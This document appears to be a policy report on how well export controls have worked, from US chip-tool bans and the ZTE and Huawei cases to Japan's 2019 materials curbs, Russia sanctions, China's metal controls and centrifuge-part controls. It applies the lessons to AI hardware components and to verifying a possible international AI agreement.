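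No government has fully tested a ban on servicing chipmaking machines. US rules bar American citizens and companies from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, but allied governments did not adopt all the same restrictions. Chinese factories also found other sources of parts and engineers. According to the House Select Committee, the older ASML machines they upgraded with these worked well enough to keep producing 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI. This shows that a partial ban did not stop production, but not how long the factories would last under a complete one.

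China's own toolmakers had also spent years stockpiling components and reducing their use of American suppliers, so Rhodium Group expected little effect when the United States blacklisted nearly all the major ones in December 2024. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security defended imposing the 2022 controls almost immediately by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile tools, as well as parts for future supercomputers.

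American toolmakers lost less business than they had feared. In 2023 Lam lost a Chinese customer that may have been its largest, but it recovered within a year. Applied Materials said the rules had closed more than 10 per cent of the Chinese market to it, but it still grew faster than its industry. Part of the reason is that Chinese companies were buying everything they could before the rules tightened, so the toolmakers' good results are also evidence that the controls were leaking.

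#### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would ban sales of the most important tools to any buyer in China. As first drafted, it would also have banned servicing any tool under US jurisdiction in an advanced Chinese factory, even if the original sale was lawful. According to Faisal, negotiators softened this so that companies such as ASML would need American permission. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls.

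In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the act and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott's agreement on 3 December covered both the act and the Chip Security Act. But on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027.

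European governments are also trying to stop the MATCH Act. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of trade ministers. Germany has its own interest, because Zeiss and Trumpf make key parts of ASML's machines. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that China provides about a fifth of ASML's sales, and that JPMorgan estimates the act could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. Japan could expect similar objections from its own companies if it considered an embargo on build-up film or glass cloth.

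### ZTE and Huawei

The control that did damage fastest was the US ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years, saying that ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American processors and optical components, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened, and the ban ended in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

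The ban on ZTE shows what losing American parts can do to an unprepared company, but it ended too soon to show whether ZTE could have replaced them. It also led to an unusual arrangement in which ZTE had to accept ten years of monitoring by a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. A government that can credibly threaten to shut a company down can demand access that no supplier's records would provide.

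Huawei was larger and better prepared when the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. *Backfire*, a study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank critical of the controls, traces the preparations to a hostile congressional report in 2012. Huawei developed its own chips and operating system, and its inventory of raw materials, including electronic components, grew by more than 86 per cent in 2018. It had also bought two photonics companies, Britain's Centre for Integrated Photonics in 2012 and Belgium's Caliopa in 2013.

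The ban immediately hurt American optical companies. Huawei accounted for 46 per cent of NeoPhotonics' sales in 2018, and the company's shares lost about a third of their value in two days, according to *Huawei row hits photonics stocks* (2019). Lumentum stopped all shipments to Huawei and expected this to reduce its sales that quarter by $30 million to $35 million.

Huawei's revenue still grew in the following year, because higher sales in China more than made up for a 14 per cent fall elsewhere. The ban covered only American goods and foreign goods with substantial American content, so Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC. Temporary licences also let it keep buying some American technology. In August 2020 the United States ended those licences and extended its ban to chips made abroad with American technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production.

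Its phone business then collapsed, as ITIF's figures show.

| Huawei's market share | Before the collapse | Lowest | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones worldwide | 20% (2019) | Almost zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| Phones in China | 38% (2020) | About 5% (2021) | About 18% (April 2025) |
| Phone processors worldwide | 16% (mid-2020) | Zero (mid-2022) | 4% (early 2025) |

Part of the fall in Huawei's phone sales came from selling Honor, its budget brand, in November 2020. Huawei and Honor together averaged 29 per cent of the Chinese market from 2022 to 2024. The stockpiles were also running down by then, so the August 2020 rule may not have caused all of the collapse. But its effect on Huawei's phone processors is fairly clear, because Huawei designed the processors, TSMC made the best ones, and Huawei had no comparable manufacturer to turn to.

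Huawei's network business hardly suffered. It had about 30 per cent of the world market for radio network equipment in 2016 and at least 31 per cent in recent figures. The equipment uses many optical parts and circuit boards, so losing American optical suppliers evidently did not cripple the business. Huawei says it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards by 2023, and its continued sales make this claim believable.

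State support also helped. State-owned China Mobile gave Huawei 60 per cent of its 5G base-station contracts in 2021, and ITIF reports that Huawei received about $30 billion from national and local government to acquire and build chip factories. Huawei's recovery therefore shows what a determined company can do with a protected home market and a great deal of public money, both of which any Chinese company building AI computers would probably have.

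#### What American companies lost

ITIF estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei from 2021 to 2024, or about $8 billion a year. Before the ban, they sold it more than $11 billion a year. The estimate starts from ITIF's finding that American suppliers once accounted for about 33 per cent of Huawei's operating costs. Licensed sales continued after 2020, and ITIF assumes they came to 15 per cent, although anecdotal evidence suggested 5 to 10. It compares that share with four scenarios of what Huawei would have bought without the controls, some of which assume that Huawei would have dropped all American technology by 2027 anyway.

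The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes high licensed sales. But suppliers' total sales may have fallen by less than their sales to Huawei. Some could sell the same parts to Huawei's competitors, such as Nokia and Ciena, whose shares rose when the ban was announced. The toolmakers' quick recovery also shows that strong demand elsewhere can make up for the loss of a banned customer. NeoPhotonics had much less chance of replacing Huawei's orders than a company with many large customers.

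A loss of market share can last longer. When the American company Teradyne could no longer sell chip-testing machines to Huawei, its Japanese rival Advantest took the business. Advantest's share of the market rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 58 per cent in 2024, and Teradyne's fell by a similar amount. Rapid growth in demand for testing AI chips also contributed to this shift. But Huawei lost nothing important, while the United States lost sales and information about what Huawei was buying. Before the ban, 33 of Huawei's 92 leading suppliers were American, and Huawei's orders from them must have revealed a good deal about its plans.

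#### Whether Huawei was held back

ITIF's own figures support the view that the controls partly worked. By 2024, Huawei had not fully regained its earlier revenue, and its share of the world phone market was a fifth of its former level. The House Select Committee describes the Ascend 910C as comparable to Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. American companies also have far more accelerators of every kind.

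Huawei is weakest in products that need the most advanced chips. It recovered in network equipment, where it could redesign its products around other parts, but fell behind in phones and AI accelerators, where it needed TSMC to make its chips. This is much stronger evidence for controls on advanced manufacturing than for controls on ordinary components.

### Why some controls lasted

The controls on extreme ultraviolet machines and new high-bandwidth memory covered all of China, so Chinese companies could not evade them by founding a new company, as they did with controls on other tools. The 2022 rule on link speed also covered the whole country, but it failed because Nvidia could change its product to comply. High-bandwidth memory is harder to alter in this way, since a version slow enough to be legal would leave the accelerator waiting for data.

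The lasting controls also reached every important supplier. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and all three leading memory companies depend on American tools. Teradyne's customers, by contrast, could buy from Japan. If the United States banned exports of a part that Japanese or Taiwanese companies also make, customers could likewise buy from them unless their governments joined the ban. A ban on a part that Chinese companies make well would have no lasting effect.

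Timing also mattered, though less for goods that a buyer uses up. No extreme ultraviolet machine had reached a Chinese chip factory when the ban began, so China had nothing to maintain or copy. Huawei had 15 months between its listing and the loss of TSMC, which let it stockpile chips and find other suppliers. The memory ban gave Chinese companies most of a year to stock up, but each new accelerator uses some of that stock. Lasers and build-up film are used up in the same way.

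It is hard to tell how much these features mattered, because the two controls that lasted also cover some of the world's hardest products to make. China might have failed to produce them quickly under any policy. A well-designed control on an easier product would be a better test, but none of these cases includes one.

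## The record of component controls in other industries

In other industries, governments have controlled products that are easier to make than lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory. In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three materials that South Korean manufacturers used for chips and displays. Since 2022 a coalition of governments has tried to keep ordinary electronic and mechanical parts from Russia. China has restricted exports of several metals since 2023, and nuclear suppliers have controlled parts for uranium centrifuges for about 50 years.

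### Japan's three materials

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for every shipment of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans silicon wafers, photoresist is the light-sensitive coating on which a machine prints the circuit pattern, and fluorinated polyimide is a plastic for flexible displays. The Japanese government cited national security. It was also angry that South Korea's supreme court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour in the 1940s.

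This is the closest precedent for a Japanese control on build-up film or T-glass. *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim 2024) uses Korean customs records to compare the 18 months before the announcement with the 18 months after it.

| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports before | Japan's share after | Value of imports from Japan after (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
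| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 10.9% | 12 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 39.9% | 83 |
| Photoresist | 93.6% | 93.8% | 110 |

Kim attributes the differences to two opposing pressures. The risk that Japan would refuse a licence encouraged Korean companies to stockpile Japanese goods, while the extra paperwork encouraged them to buy elsewhere. Japan's initial share largely determined which pressure was stronger. Photoresist buyers had almost no other suppliers, so they nearly doubled their purchases in July 2019, then bought much less for several months while they used up the stock. Hydrogen fluoride buyers already had other suppliers, and their purchases from Japan fell by more than 80 per cent in the first month.

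A concentration index for the whole market would have been a poor guide to these results. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, report that China supplied 63 per cent of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports in 2018, Japan 32 per cent and Taiwan 4 per cent. (Their shares differ from Kim's because they cover a different period.) These country shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,050, far above the American threshold for high concentration, but Japan, which imposed the control, was only the second-largest supplier.

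#### How much Japan withheld

Kim writes that Japan never enforced any restriction, but *Disrupting Supply Chains*, by Haggard and Kim, reports that Japan effectively blocked exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months, until mid-November, while it allowed photoresist exports from August and polyimide exports from September. Asia Economy, a Korean newspaper, also attributes a Japanese producer's losses to the government's failure to grant permits. The collapse in hydrogen fluoride sales was therefore probably not just the result of customers choosing other suppliers.

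Makioka and Zhang note that the photoresist control covered only special types, mainly those for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which made up less than 1 per cent of the customs category by quantity. Japan's steady 94 per cent share therefore mostly reflects photoresist that it had not restricted.

Samsung bought six to ten months' supply of the restricted type from a joint venture in Belgium between JSR, a Japanese photoresist maker, and the research institute imec. The factory was outside Japan's jurisdiction, but the supplier still depended on Japanese technology. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the control raised the value of Korean photoresist imports from Belgium in the third quarter of 2019 to about ten times what it would otherwise have been.

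#### Where the replacements came from

Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan and the United States rose after the announcement. China's share of imports also rose, from 52 per cent in 2018 to 78 per cent by July 2022, according to Asia Economy. But total imports, including those from China, were shrinking, so much of the replacement supply must have come from inside South Korea. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reports that SoulBrain doubled its planned production of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride and that SK Materials succeeded in making the gas.

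*Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that the Korean companies able to make the restricted materials expanded their factories and then sold more, but did not spend more on research. They probably had much of the necessary knowledge already and lacked customers willing to switch. According to Kwon's Korean summary of reporting by the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, Samsung executives would have preferred to keep their Japanese materials but felt they could not ignore the government.

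Replacing photoresist has taken much longer. SemiMedia (2025), a trade publication, puts South Korea's reliance on Japanese photoresist at 93.2 per cent in 2018 and 65.4 per cent in 2024. Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* gives a smaller fall, from 88.3 per cent in 2019 to 77.4 per cent in 2022. Some of the fall may reflect production by Japanese companies in other countries.

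#### The effect on chip production

South Korean chip factories kept running. Makioka and Zhang found a dip in Korean chip exports in late 2019 but consider it inconclusive because demand for memory was weak at the time. South Korea's semiconductor output rose 23.9 per cent in 2020, according to official figures that the journalist Kim reported in *Industrial Production Declines for the First Time in 20 Years*. Haggard and Kim found no statistically significant change in the profitability of Korean chip companies between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019.

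Kwon reports that Japanese suppliers lost about 6 billion yen a year in hydrogen fluoride sales to South Korea. One producer's annual profit fell 90 per cent, and it did not expect the business to recover. South Korea raised its budget for developing materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won in 2020. The increase was about twenty times the Japanese producers' lost annual sales. In March 2023, Japan agreed to restore the old licensing arrangements, according to *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), a statement from its trade ministry, METI.

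Build-up film and T-glass resemble photoresist more than hydrogen fluoride, because Japanese companies have at least 90 per cent of each market. A Chinese buyer expecting controls would therefore stockpile first and find substitutes slowly. But build-up film is hard to stockpile because it has a short shelf life. Ajinomoto also makes nearly all of it in Japan, so there is no equivalent of the Belgian factory. The closest alternative would be to buy finished substrates from Taiwan or South Korea.

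South Korea's experience is much better evidence of how buyers react to the threat of an embargo than of how long they could last without the material. Japan soon approved most shipments to South Korea, whereas a control meant to stop Ascend production would have to block shipments for years.

### Ordinary parts for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and their partners restricted 50 types of goods that Russian weapons makers need. These goods make up the Common High Priority list and include integrated circuits, ball bearings and machine tools. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks how many of them still reach Russia.

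Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) find in the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the value of Russia's imports of listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period, although its war industry needed more of them. Direct sales from the coalition almost stopped. China's share of the imports rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to about 75 per cent.

The results varied widely between products. The table combines findings from that edition and the first edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026).

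| Goods | What happened after the controls |
|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | Russia could not replace its earlier supply; Hong Kong became the main source |
| Bearings, optical and other mechanical components | Probably little decline, with more from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports rose, mostly from China at very high prices |
| Discrete electronics, cameras and navigation equipment | China replaced much of the supply, and India briefly became a large source |

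The true fall in total imports may well be smaller than half. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so the tracker relies on the sales that other countries report, and Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that these figures undercount evasion. An earlier report from the same institute, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10 per cent below their level before the sanctions, and that companies based in coalition countries had made almost half of them. The two reports cover somewhat different goods and periods.

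Ukrainian investigators have also taken apart captured and crashed Russian weapons. According to the same summary, almost all the foreign components found on the battlefield came from coalition companies. Russian designers evidently still preferred Western parts and could get enough of them, even though Chinese goods dominated total imports.

#### What Russia pays

By 2025 Russia was paying about four times what China's other customers paid for listed Chinese goods, a premium of about 300 per cent. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that Russia's premium over world prices, across all its suppliers, was below 50 per cent for most of the war. The two figures compare Russia with different groups of buyers, and both depend heavily on how researchers treat unusual prices and mixed units.

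A study from the Bank of Finland reached a lower figure for China. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026), it found that Chinese prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* gives an example from the same study. Russian imports of Chinese ball bearings rose 76 per cent in value while their volume fell 13 per cent, so the price of each unit of volume doubled:

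1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2.0

Quality may have fallen too. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) found that Russia had turned to lower-quality suppliers in China, Turkey and Kazakhstan. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) calculates that countries outside the coalition fully replaced two-thirds of the strategic products Russia had lost. That figure counts kinds of product, so the remaining third could include the most important ones.

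#### Rerouting, and one way to stop it

Coalition exports of network equipment to Russia's customs union partners increased after the invasion, mainly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. According to the tracker, almost all of the rise in exports of wireless and communications goods came under a single customs code, 8517.62, which also covers optical transceivers. Analysts could see the suspicious increase but could not tell which goods went on to Russia. In larger trading centres such as Hong Kong and Turkey, ordinary trade in listed goods is so large that it hides any re-exports.

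Pressure on banks seems to have worked faster than customs checks. India's monthly sales to Russia of discrete electronics and similar goods rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million by September. In July, the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions for financing such trade. Risinger and colleagues think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade may also have contributed. The threat of sanctions had less visible effect on China, which remained the main supplier.

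Of the AI components, cooling equipment most resembles these goods, since many companies make it and Chinese manufacturers can supply most of it. Even the premium Russia pays would not deter an AI developer, because quadrupling the price of 300 couplings from $60 each would add only $54,000 to a rack worth millions. Chinese data centres can also buy from competing domestic suppliers, whereas Russia pays high prices because it depends on another country's factories.

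The controls also cost the coalition little, because Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the coalition's exports of these goods. China buys so much that a similar control would be far more expensive. Investigators also could not recover parts from a working data centre, as Ukrainians do from crashed drones and missiles.

### China's metals

China's control over critical metals comes more from refining than from mining. Gallium occurs in small amounts in aluminium ore in many countries, but China does almost all the refining. Akimitsu puts the concentration index at about 9,800 for gallium production and 8,100 for rare-earth processing. For every mineral with published reserves, he finds that reserves are the least concentrated stage of supply and refining is the most concentrated. Other countries could therefore build their own refining capacity, given time and a reason to pay for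 it.

China has introduced export controls on critical minerals in stages, starting with gallium and germanium in 2023. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more and extended its rules to some foreign-made goods. Most of the later measures are now on hold, but officials can bring them back quickly.

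| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales to American military users | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The dates for the gallium ban come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban remains. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a Global Rift newsletter article, points out that the suspensions never covered the April 2025 licences.

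#### Prices and detours

Prices outside China rose steeply. The price-reporting agency Fastmarkets put germanium at just over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 and nearly $5,000 in September 2025. Another agency, Argus, found that the European price of dysprosium tripled within about a month of the April 2025 controls, to $850 a kilogram. Shortages did more harm than high prices. In May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it had run short of magnets.

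China banned direct sales of antimony, gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, but some metal still reached American buyers through other countries. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the five months from December 2024, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and traders apparently arranged the new routes within weeks of the ban.

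#### What China gained

China won concessions, including on AI chips. In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the decision to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China was linked to an agreement on magnets. That month Washington also lifted a recent ban on selling chip-design software to China. After Trump and Xi met that autumn, the United States suspended its new rule on firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies, and China suspended its October controls.

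AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the Chinese suspension as part of that wider deal. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports that both governments formalised an extension in November 2026, ahead of another expected meeting between the two leaders. Both suspensions now end on the same day, unless the governments extend them again. It is hard to say how much of this China achieved through its controls on metals, because the deal also covered tariffs and other disputes. But each side evidently valued the other's suspension enough to keep extending its own.

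The controls have also encouraged competitors. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium at its plant in Malaysia, becoming the first commercial producer outside China. Two months later the Pentagon guaranteed the American company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, though the guarantee covers rare earths that China had not restricted. The United States, Australia and Japan are backing a plant in Western Australia designed to produce 100 tonnes of gallium a year, about a tenth of world output. These projects will probably weaken China's position more in the 2030s than in the next year or two.

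Of the four AI parts, optics is the most directly exposed to controls of this kind, because China also requires licenses to export the indium phosphide used to make lasers. The main difference from gallium is that Japanese companies already make indium phosphide wafers in quantity, whereas gallium buyers had almost no established refiner outside China.

Restrictions aimed at one country can also affect others. When China banned some exports to Japan in January 2026, experts warned that South Korea could suffer too, because Korean companies use processed Japanese materials that depend on Chinese minerals (The Korea Times, 2026).

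### Parts for uranium centrifuges

Nuclear suppliers have the longest experience of learning about buyers from their orders. A plant that enriches uranium for a bomb needs thousands of nearly identical centrifuges, and most countries that have secretly tried to build such a plant had to order many of the parts abroad. A supplier that refuses an order and reports it still alerts its government that someone is trying to buy these parts.

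Pakistan's orders for centrifuge parts alerted outsiders to its enrichment programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistani agents ordered parts from European firms. Many of the sales were legal because export lists covered complete centrifuges more clearly than their components. In 1978 a British member of parliament questioned an order for electrical equipment supposedly meant for a textile mill. Britain tightened its controls, and American officials soon concluded that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant.

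The warning did not stop Pakistan's programme. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it wanted Pakistan's help. In 1984, supplier governments described centrifuge parts in more detail in their shared list, but Pakistan already had its plant by then. The controls and refused orders probably delayed the programme, though nobody can say with confidence by how much.

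#### A missed programme and a false alarm

During the 1980s, Iraq bought a great deal of equipment for its nuclear programme without revealing the programme's scale. It spread its orders among many Western companies and bought general industrial equipment that few export lists covered. Inspectors who entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War found a much larger programme than Western intelligence agencies had expected. In 1992, supplier governments responded with a second export control list, for goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

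A decade later, analysts made the opposite mistake. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and the Central Intelligence Agency concluded that they were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. The intelligence about the purchase was accurate, but the tubes had more than one plausible use. Transceivers and cooling equipment pose the same difficulty, because ordinary data centres buy them too.

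#### The Khan network

From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They avoided established suppliers by ordering parts from workshops in countries with weaker controls. A Malaysian company made thousands of components for Libya, and the network shipped them through Dubai. The company said it did not know what the parts were for. Officials who watched only the traditional European suppliers would have missed these orders.

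American and British intelligence agencies eventually penetrated the network with the help of informants. In October 2003 they had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. But the officials had missed another container of parts on the same ship, and it reached Libya, which reported it in March 2004.

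Inspectors have since tried to get information from suppliers more systematically. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks companies to voluntarily report suspicious enquiries, including those they turn down. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further by requiring Iran to buy listed nuclear-related goods through a channel supervised by the UN Security Council. Any purchase of these goods outside the channel would have broken the agreement, so inspectors who discovered one would not have had to work out what it was for.

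Factories make high-layer circuit boards to a customer's drawings, as they do centrifuge parts. But Huawei can order its boards from Chinese factories, while Pakistan, Iraq and Libya needed foreign factories to make their centrifuge parts. Legitimate demand for centrifuge parts was also tiny, whereas companies around the world buy complex circuit boards.

An international AI agreement could still borrow the idea of a declared channel and require every large purchase of AI server boards to go through it. Inspectors could then prove a violation by finding one large undeclared order, without having to estimate a country's total computing power.

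### Comparing the four controls

The estimates of time bought in this table are judgements, because nobody can observe what buyers would have done without the controls.

| Control | Time bought | Leakage | Cost to the controlling side | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's materials | No visible delay to chip production | Photoresist from a Japanese venture in Belgium | About 6 billion yen a year in lost sales | Details of each buyer, until buyers left |
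| Parts for Russia | Months of severe shortage, longer for chips | High, especially for mechanical parts | Small overall, larger for Russia's neighbours | Trade patterns and parts from recovered weapons |
| China's metals | Weeks or months of disruption abroad | Antimony through Thailand and Mexico | Some lost sales and new foreign competitors | Details of foreign buyers on licence applications |
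| Centrifuge parts | Possibly years | High through the Khan network | Small, because few legitimate buyers existed | Early warning about Pakistan, but poor information about Iraq |

Japan and China both used licences to put pressure on another government, and both controlled at least one material with few other sources. China won more concessions because its delays stopped factories, while Japan approved most shipments before South Korean companies ran short. But the shortages also gave governments a reason to pay for refineries that had never been profitable. A country has to cause some damage to win concessions, and that damage encourages buyers to become independent of it.

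Japan also lost information about buyers through denial. Makioka and Zhang explain that exporters had to describe the buyer and the exact product for each individual licence. Japan could have learned a good deal about South Korean users of hydrogen fluoride this way, but those users cut their purchases from Japan by almost 90 per cent. Under Iran's procurement channel, buyers had a reason to keep reporting because the channel was also the legal way to get the goods. A government that mainly wanted to know who was building AI data centres would do better to keep allowing sales of the parts, on condition that buyers reported where the parts were going.
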